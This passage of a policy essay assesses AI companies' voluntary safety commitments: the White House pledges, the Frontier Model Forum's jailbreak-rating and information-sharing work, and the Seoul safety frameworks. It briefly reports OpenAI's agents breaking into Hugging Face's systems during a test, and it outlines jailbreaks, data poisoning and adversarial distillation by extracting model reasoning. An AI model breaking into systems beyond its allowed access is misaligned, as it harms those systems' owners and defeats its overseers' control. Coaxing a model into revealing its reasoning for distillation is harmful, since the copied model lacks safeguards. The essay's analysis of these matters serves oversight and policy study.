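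Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was harsher. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told the publication that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but excluded jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). OpenAI's bounty excluded all problems with its models. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger named in the commitments. Meta replied that it did test for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

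Transformer also cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower told the *Post* that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. The commitments set no minimum length for testing, so one rushed week still counted as testing under them.

### Sixteen companies, thirty indicators

The most thorough assessment came in 2025, when Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the original text. Public reporting has seven indicators, for example, and rewards for outside reports have two.

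Two of the researchers separately looked for evidence and scored each of the 16 companies 1 or 0 on each of the 30 indicators. They counted only what a company had itself made public by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship model. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused many of the disagreements.

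OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43% and Scale AI 40%. Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI scored 37%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

The overall average score differs between versions of the study by Wang and colleagues. It is 52% in the abstract on the publication page and 53.3% in the results section. Most of the difference comes from Palantir's score. An earlier set of scores gives Palantir no points for protecting model weights, which leaves 11 companies at zero and produces the widely quoted average of 17% for that commitment. The revised set gives Palantir all three points, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero.

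The table uses the revised scores. The averages for the two groups of signatories are calculated from the individual results, and Apple appears only in the first column.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | July 2023 signatories | September 2023 signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated media | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 76% | 61% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 71% | 41% |
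| Information sharing | 53% | 75% | 38% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 57% | 21% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% | 43% | 33% |
| Rewards for outside reports | 34% | 71% | 6% |
| Model-weight security | 23% | 38% | 13% |
| All 30 indicators | 53% | 69% | 45% |

The scores in the top row are inflated because companies that make no audio or image models automatically received the points for those categories. Amazon, for example, got its point for marking AI-generated audio because its Nova model doesn't produce any. Without this commitment, the overall average falls to 47%.

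The 53% for information sharing also needs unpacking, since this is the commitment closest to real coordination. It combines four indicators:

- All 16 companies belonged to a forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body.
- Nine received the point for sharing non-public information with other companies.
- Seven received the point for belonging to a forum that circulates information about risks.
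- Two, OpenAI and Anthropic, shared information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

Without the point that every company received, the average is 37.5%. Even that is a generous measure of how much information the companies shared. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon the points for sharing with companies and for circulating risks because it was a member of the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon earned another point by joining the consortium, so three of the four points came from membership of two organisations. Amazon may well have warned its rivals about dangerous flaws, but its score would be the same if it hadn't.

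### When silence counts as failure

A company that keeps a commitment but publishes no evidence of it scores zero under this method. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that only the public-reporting commitment required companies to publish anything. They defend the method by arguing that the companies made their promises in public and have spoken in favour of transparency.

How much this matters varies by commitment. The low score for weight security is poor evidence of careless security. Companies have good reason not to describe how they guard their model weights, since the description might help a thief. They also have a strong commercial reason to guard them, because training a frontier model already cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023. Bug bounties, however, must be publicised to attract reports, so most of the eight companies that scored zero on them probably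 had no suitable programme.

Information sharing is harder to judge because a private warning from one company to another would leave no public trace, and the recipient might not be free to reveal it. The score could therefore be too low, although it could also be too high because of the points for membership.

The method can also overrate companies, because it relies on what they publish about themselves. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming despite the rushed week of testing for GPT-4o, because no indicator covers how long or how well a company tests. It also received full marks for its bug bounties, months after Stein-Perlman's criticism. OpenAI's programme may have improved since then, but Google and Meta also earned a point for bounties that, as of July 2024, excluded jailbreaks.

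Wang and colleagues rejected some of the companies' claims. Meta argued that it met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers didn't count public information towards that commitment. Salesforce cited its bug bounty but didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

### Early and late signatories

The July signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%. The first group had seven members and the whole set eventually had sixteen, but the later signatories were also a different kind of company, so the gap doesn't clearly support the small-group argument. Several of them mostly don't develop models, so a promise to protect unreleased weights had little bearing on their business. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's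 existing business practices fitted the commitments better.

Public reporting allows the fairest comparison because it is the only commitment that a company breaks by disclosing nothing. On that commitment, the gap narrows from 24 percentage points to 15.

Inflection was an exception among the first seven signatories, scoring 37%, below the average for the companies that signed in September. The other six averaged 74%, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the time of the study. Their high scores could reflect Forum membership, greater resources or the fact that they were all building powerful models. Inflection was the only one of the seven outside the Forum, and one company is too few to separate these explanations.

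The number of signatories could hardly have affected how well each company kept its commitments, because nothing in the White House text made Google's safety measures depend on Meta's, and nobody gave the companies a way to check on each other. The episode is better evidence that a few companies are easy to bring together, at least when a government invites them and the promises require little of them.

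### What changed because of the commitments

Much of what the companies promised was already normal practice. The law firm Slaughter and May observed in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies already red-teamed their models before release and that several already published some information about them. All 16 signatories reported their models' capabilities, but a company selling a model would want to do that anyway.

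The scores don't show whether the companies' conduct changed, because Wang and colleagues did not score conduct from before July 2023. When they used an AI search tool to find extra documents, they asked what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a practice that began months before the commitments could still earn a point. They also scored only signatories, which excluded xAI, whose results might have given some indication of how a frontier developer behaves without the commitments.

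FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* found some evidence that the commitments had encouraged companies to report on their progress. Google published an update in 2023, and Salesforce published one in 2024 that reported better red-teaming and less toxic output from one of its features. Anthropic set up a page listing what it has done on each of its commitments. Without the commitments, the companies would probably not have published these reports in this form, though they might still have done the work described.

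Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, ten months after promising to join a body of this kind. That promise may have encouraged them, but they had other reasons to join, including a new set of safety commitments that both signed in Seoul the same month.

Transformer reported no case in which a signatory gave up revenue to keep its commitments during the first year, and the release of GPT-4o suggests that meeting a launch date could take priority over careful testing. This fits the prediction that promises with no penalty for breaking them hold while they are easy to keep, but GPT-4o is only one release.

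### After January 2025

Donald Trump repealed the Biden administration's executive order on AI after returning to office in January 2025, as he had promised. The commitments were separate from the order, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid them.

Between the election and the inauguration, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would stick to their commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about responsible AI or working with the government. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and the article quotes no reply from the other seven, which included Google and Meta.

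Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected the new administration to put less pressure on companies to act in the public interest. Reminders from the White House had been the closest thing the commitments had to enforcement. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought the companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas the commitments covered. If so, the companies would behave much the same without White House pressure, but the commitments had probably had little effect on them in the first place.

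It is unclear whether the commitments still apply in late 2026. The White House Accord of 2026 is a separate agreement, and the 2023 text doesn't specify whose regulations would end the commitments. A company could argue that laws in the EU, California and New York now cover some of the same issues, such as public reporting. That argument would be harder to make for the promise to share information with rivals.

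## The Frontier Model Forum, 2023 to 2026

The White House commitments included only one definite step for companies to take with their rivals, which was to found or join a forum on safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched such a forum, the Frontier Model Forum, on July 26, 2023. In a joint statement that Anthropic published, they set it four aims: to advance safety research, identify good practice, share knowledge with governments and researchers, and support the use of AI on society's biggest problems.

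### Structure and members

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations. These organizations may lobby, but the Forum says in *Our mission* that it does not. Chris Meserole has been its executive director since late 2023, and each member company has a representative on its board. Four of the six board members named in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) hold policy or public-affairs posts, and none has a title that suggests control over when a model is released.

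In the Forum's launch text, *Our purpose*, the founders also promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds. The Forum's current governance description mentions only the director and the companies' board, so the member companies appear to oversee the Forum alone.

Members' fees pay for the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. OpenAI's planned spending on computing for 2026 averages about $3 million every half hour. The Forum's budget can pay for a small staff, expert meetings and reports, but not for a laboratory that tests every new model.

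Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and no company has joined since. The six members include four of the five American developers with the most computing power, and those four have about 90% of the five's total. The fifth, xAI, is not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer.

The Forum's capability requirement would probably not exclude Chinese developers. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was only 93 days behind the leaders in December 2026, so its maker would probably qualify. The Forum's *Membership* also requires a company to publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models, publish guidelines for managing them, support outside research and help fund the Forum's work for at least three years. The company must also show that it has safety reviews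 that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release, though it need not have ever delayed one.

### The AI Safety Fund

The four founders set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with three philanthropic organisations (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences) and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund totals $12 million. The annual report does not break this down by donor, so it is unclear how much came from the companies. Amazon and Meta are not listed as donors.

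The Meridian Institute, an American non-profit, ran the fund at first. In the first round of grants, 12 recipients received $4 million for work on biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour in AI systems. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum took over. In November 2025 the Forum awarded another $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on subjects including cybersecurity and AI agents. The two rounds total $9.2 million, but Meserole gives a total of more than $10 million in a letter in the same report. Grants outside the two rounds may explain the difference.

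One grant helped the research group SecureBio build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work on viruses. Many of the questions are based on original photographs and microscope images. A model that answers them well could help someone who has the textbook knowledge but not the practical skill. Companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use the test. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. As of the annual report, it had not released them, pending a review of whether doing so would be dangerous.

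Olson's theory would expect a small group to provide this kind of good. SecureBio's test is just as useful to Anthropic if Google also runs it, and no law required either company to help pay for it. But the amount was tiny by industry standards, philanthropists supplied some of it, and a developer whose model gets a worrying score can decide for itself how to respond.

### Publications and the jailbreak scale

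By the end of July 2026, the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports, according to its list of *Publications*. They cover subjects such as how to measure training computation, test models for biological and cyber risks, and secure AI agents. A brief from March 2025 proposes publishing some biosafety test results, sharing others only with trusted experts, and keeping the rest inside the company. Another, from May 2025, describes an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for further tests or stronger safeguards.

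The Forum offers its 18 briefs as guidance, and eight have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in the title. Their effect on members is hard to isolate. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Forum reports that every member has published a frontier safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. All six had already promised such frameworks in Seoul in May 2024, so the Forum probably wasn't the reason they exist, though it may have made them more alike.

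In November 2026, the Forum announced a more practical product in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, a method for scoring jailbreaks that unlock a model's hacking abilities. Assessors consider how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broadly it works across tasks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens the framework to CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

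Anthropic had earlier published its own severity scale, noting that the industry had not agreed on one. In July 2026, after the US government lifted export controls on two Anthropic models, the company said it was working on a shared version with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Quartz (2026) reported. The four axes Anthropic described then are nearly the same as the Forum's. Government pressure therefore seems to have contributed at least partly to this cooperation. Five of the six members, all but Meta, supplied statements supporting the launch. The Forum is taking public comments until December 21, 2026, and still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores.

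In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave writes that when outside researchers report a jailbreak, companies dispute how serious it is, set their own timetable for a fix and don't guarantee that they will act at all. A common severity scale would reduce the disputes over seriousness, but it wouldn't change who sets the timetable or guarantee that companies act.

### How members share information

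In March 2025, all six members signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. This was 20 months after the launch, which is slow for such a small group and for cooperation that requires little of its members. Legal work accounts for much of the delay. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and counsel. Meanwhile, it arranged some warnings less formally, for example by notifying researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published.

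The agreement covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security. Jailbreaks belong here, as does data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who might be behind an attack, how it works and what technical traces it leaves.
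- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons, skill at cyberattacks, or a model's capacity to act autonomously.

Suppose that the fictional companies Alder and Birch are both members, and Alder's staff find a jailbreak that gets their model to write working attack code. Because the jailbreak is a vulnerability, the agreement lets Alder share it but doesn't require it to. If Alder shares it, the jailbreak goes through the Forum's confidential channel to the people at other member companies who work on such problems. Birch's team finds that it works on their model too and trains the model to refuse.

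The agreement limits what Birch may do with the information. The Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and generating training data to close known safety gaps. These limits protect Alder's intellectual property and help keep the exchange within competition law. Some legal doubt remains. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026, Meserole (2026) asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law.

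Limits on how companies use shared information matter most for warnings about capabilities of concern. If a company warns a rival that its next model can break into well-defended networks, it also reveals roughly how strong that model is. In models of AI races, sharing this information can speed up a close race, but it can also let companies check whether a rival is keeping to an agreement. Even if the rival is allowed to use the warning only to make AI safer, its managers will still know about the model's strength when they next set a release date.

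Governments are outside the arrangement. The Forum wants to explore sharing with them, but it argues that joining a sharing scheme should not trigger a legal duty to report incidents, because companies would then tell each other less. In its slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, also titled *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum states that it has no role in mandatory incident reporting. Its argument is reasonable, and aviation and nuclear power have faced the same tension. The drawback is that six companies could all know about a serious flaw while no regulator does, unless a separate law requires one of them to report it.

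### What members have exchanged

In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous purposes. The May 2026 brief credited the shared information with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

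This is better evidence than Wang and colleagues had for 2024, when a company could earn points for sharing information just by belonging to the Forum. However, neither document gives any numbers, names a sender or describes a flaw that one member fixed because another had warned it. An outsider can't tell whether the companies exchange warnings every week or have done so a handful of times, whether one company supplies most of them, or how long a warning takes to arrive. Outsiders also don't know whether any member has told the others about a dangerous capability in a model it had not yet released, which would be the most valuable warning and the hardest for a company to give.

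Some of this secrecy is justified because publishing a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to a yearly count of warnings, which they couldn't use.

Outside tests show large differences between members' safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by Gleave's organisation FAR.AI, reports tests of how well four models resisted attempts to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, while testers broke the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for under $300 each. By then, Google had been party to the sharing agreement for 16 months. Its model was older than Anthropic's, so the comparison may be unfair to Google. But FAR.AI also drew up a minimum standard based only on defences that developers already used, which suggests that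 the developers of the weaker models had not adopted available techniques.

### Joint action against distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains the other's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published complaints about outsiders distilling their models without permission. The Forum released its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) on February 23, the same day Anthropic published its complaint.

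The brief names no company or country. It describes how someone might coax a model into revealing its step-by-step reasoning, or ask it to grade answers and explain the grades, and then use the replies as training data. The Forum argues that this is a safety problem because a model distilled this way acquires dangerous abilities without the safeguards. It may write attack code nearly as well as the original but have had little or no training to refuse.

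Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 6, 2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. Members very probably have used the Forum this way, but no public account describes the evidence they exchanged, and Bloomberg did not name Microsoft, Amazon or Meta as participants. Meserole's testimony two months later discussed both distillation and information sharing but did not confirm the effort.

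Reactions depended on what people thought the companies were protecting. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, treated the matter as industrial espionage, and its *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) calls the cooperation a strong first step. *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, in the London business paper City AM, describes companies defending their commercial advantage against rivals who were eroding their pricing power.

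Both descriptions can be true, and Meserole made a serious case for the first. Foreign rivals could use copied abilities against the United States, and when they publish the resulting models, criminals anywhere can use them without safeguards. Meserole cited a report that attackers had already used DeepSeek's models.

The companies would want to stop distillation even if it were perfectly safe, because it lets competitors sell a similar product without paying for the research. A company also gives up almost nothing by warning another about a copier, since the copier is taking business from both. The Forum's definitions also depend more on permission than on danger. Its brief counts distillation from an openly licensed model as authorised, although a model trained that way can lack safeguards just as completely. If safety were the main concern, the companies would probably worry at least as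 much about what a distilled model can do as about whether its maker broke a company's terms.

One further safety argument comes from the race models. If Chinese developers depend on copying, stopping them would widen the leaders' margin, and a wider margin makes it easier to slow down. That only helps if the leaders use the time for safety, and it does nothing about the race among the leaders. The efforts to stop copying also have to work. The 93-day gap in December 2026 came eight months after Bloomberg's report, though nobody knows how large it would have been otherwise. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the industry's own defences are necessary but insufficient and that the government has to act as well.

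The effort against distillation is real coordination with some safety benefit, but the companies would probably have done it out of self-interest anyway. It is therefore weak evidence that they will sacrifice their own interests for safety.

### Durability and obligation

The Forum has lasted better than any other joint arrangement among frontier developers. It has operated for more than three years, through a change of president, lawsuits and intense competition between its members, and no member has left. It has also produced a practical result, the sharing agreement, which gives six rivals a lawful and confidential way to warn each other. The agreement took a year to build, and that work had to be done before a crisis made it urgent. Negotiations among fifty companies would almost certainly have been harder, so the Forum gives some support to the small-group argument.

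The Forum may have lasted largely because it requires little of its members. The membership criteria and the sharing agreement don't require a member to run a particular test, meet a minimum standard, delay a release or withhold a model. The criteria include no penalty for falling short of them. OpenAI was already a member when, according to the *Washington Post*, it rushed through its safety tests of GPT-4o in a week. A member can also leave a rival's warning unanswered, and the other members may never find out.

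The Forum's founders never gave it the job of policing them, so it would be unfair to call it a failure on these grounds. But nothing it has published shows a member giving up revenue or time because of a decision made there. In September 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the three companies had begun planning a separate body because they wanted common rules on testing before release.

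## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the frameworks they produced

On May 21, 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced commitments in which AI companies promised to hold back a model in some circumstances. Sixteen companies signed at first: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), xAI and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI joined later. The signatories included all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which has never required its members to hold back a model. They also included xAI, which never signed the White House commitments, and three Chinese companies (Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI).

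### What the companies promised

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), restates the eight White House commitments in short form and adds more demanding ones. Each company agreed to:

- publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025;
- set thresholds in it at which a risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it, explain how it chose them and give examples;
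- set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards couldn't keep the risk below the threshold.

The promise not to deploy added to the White House commitments, which did not specify what a company should do if its tests found a danger. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, specifically welcomed the promise, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

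Each company, however, sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed one and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, but no one else can veto its decisions. The companies' commitments contain no penalties, and a company can change its approach as long as it publishes its reasons. Governments wanted more uniform thresholds, and 27 countries agreed in Seoul to develop shared ones for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

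The Seoul commitments do not make one company's restraint depend on another's, so they too are parallel promises. However, their common deadline made it easy to see which companies had kept them.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, proposed safety frameworks of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs the same year. Google DeepMind published its first one days before the summit. Nine more companies had followed by March 2025, a month after the deadline, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks, including a draft from xAI.

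The count was still twelve at the end of 2025. The table follows METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists what each signatory has published.

| Status in late 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something else (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
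| Published nothing (6) | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, TII, Z.ai |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts IBM and Samsung as failures too, for a total of eight broken promises out of twenty. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an expert panel grades nine AI companies, found that Z.ai and Mistral still had no public framework by its cut-off date of June 3, 2026. The index does not cover the other four companies that had published nothing, so their status in late 2026 is less certain.

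The cluster of frameworks published around the deadline is some of the best evidence that a voluntary commitment changed what companies did. No American law required a framework at the time, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Companies knew those duties were coming, which may partly explain the timing. Two large developers that never signed, DeepSeek and Alibaba, also had no public framework in June 2026, while five of the seven signatories in the index had one. But publishing a document takes little effort, and these figures are not evidence that the companies handled their models any differently.

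All five leading American developers published frameworks. The eight companies that didn't were mostly well behind the frontier. They have a partial excuse, because the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and a company with no such model could argue that it had nothing to put in a framework. That excuse is weaker for Z.ai, one of the stronger Chinese developers.

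### What the frameworks share

The December 2025 edition of METR's comparison records which of nine elements each framework contains.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | None |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
| A way to update the framework | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
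| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

The elements common to every framework are the least burdensome for a company. The Seoul text covers both development and deployment, but only six of the twenty signatories had conditions for halting both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

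Some of those conditions are also weak. OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on release and may accept any remaining risk. Google DeepMind gives only examples of when it would consider a risk acceptable, so it could accept risks in other cases. METR counts xAI as having a condition for halting deployment because xAI requires its models to score below certain limits. One limit is a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

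Most of the frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and many cover the automation of AI research. Beyond that, companies differ on what a framework is for. Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation and models that escape human control. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

### One threshold in three versions

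Nearly every framework addresses the danger that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. METR's excerpts show that three companies define this danger differently.

| Company | When stronger safeguards apply or release is allowed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High" level) | Stronger safeguards apply if the model gives a novice meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
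| Amazon | Stronger safeguards apply if the model's expert-level instruction would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Other public research and tools |
| xAI | Release is allowed if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry | Nothing |

Suppose a new model would give a novice far more help in making a known pathogen than the internet of 2021 could, but no more than a rival's chatbot already does. The model would cross OpenAI's threshold as worded, but Amazon could argue that such a model does not cross Amazon's threshold, because the rival's chatbot is now one of the public tools. A baseline that includes other companies' models rises whenever one of them releases a dangerous model, so each release makes the next one easier to justify. Amazon also asks whether the novice could reliably make and use the weapon, which is harder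 to demonstrate than making it.

xAI's rule tests refusals instead of ability. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens passes if it declines to share that knowledge, although someone who stole its weights or found a jailbreak could still get at it. The rule does have the advantage that anyone with the questions and access to the model could check whether xAI had kept it. Checking OpenAI's or Amazon's threshold requires experts to judge what counts as "meaningful" help or "material" uplift.

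Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found this vagueness throughout. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including pausing development, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits.

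Comparison with nuclear power is harsh on an industry that wrote its first framework in 2023. Stelling and colleagues also used a fairer benchmark, the best existing practice among the companies. A company that copied that practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The companies have copied too few of each other's better ideas to suggest a race to the top. Stelling and colleagues found that some had even weakened their commitments without a clear justification, although the Seoul text requires them to publish their reasons.

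### Whether a threshold has ever held back a model

The clearest test of the promise not to deploy came in August 2026. OpenAI's framework rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity, its highest level, if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. The company paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, suggested that no leading developer had previously slowed down because of its own model's abilities.

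Further tests confirmed the suspicion. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running it. On September 1, OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating, the first for any model, but judged its new safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that Astra was out by September 4, four weeks after the first warning.

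A threshold delayed a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to research. Monitoring alone used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used.

It is less clear how much of this the threshold caused. OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks because its agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. The incident gave OpenAI good reason to improve its security whatever its framework required. By then, California law also required it to follow its own framework. The Seoul commitments deserve even less credit, since OpenAI had first published the framework five months before signing them.

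Whether OpenAI followed its own rules is debatable. For a Critical model, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI halted only the work that did not meet its new controls. It could fairly reply that those controls were the required safeguards, so work that met them could continue. But OpenAI was still defining the controls after it had built the model, and it judged for itself whether they were sufficient. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also began to rewrite the framework that same month, now that its models were reaching the top thresholds.

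OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security in June 2025, when its models neared its High threshold for biology. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in 2026 and released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public in June, but it is unclear whether a threshold required this. OpenAI pulled the release of GPT-6.1 in late September because of security worries, according to Hale (2026) in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, but it is also unclear whether a threshold required that.

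The best-documented breaches concern the frameworks. Eight are missing, and the Future of Life Institute found that xAI lacked the procedure the Seoul text requires for connecting its thresholds to release decisions. It also found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. A company that removes such a pledge from its framework has arguably broken its Seoul commitment, even if it never releases a dangerous model.

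Proving that a company broke its commitments by releasing a model would be much harder. An outsider would need to know what the model could do before release, what safeguards the company had in place and what it meant by words such as "severe". Stelling and colleagues concluded that the vague wording makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments.

### From promises to law

Laws now require some of what the companies promised in Seoul. In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable levels of risk. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined, though the Act still applies to it. Mistral, which has not published a framework,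 may therefore have to give one to the AI Office.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to describe their thresholds, and to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

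The companies' work very probably shaped these laws. Frameworks, thresholds and matching safeguards appeared in company policies before they appeared in statutes, and twelve published frameworks made it hard for the industry to argue that nobody could write one. The laws have since influenced the companies too. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers published or expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Anthropic now has a compliance framework for its legal duties, separate from its policy on the most extreme risks.

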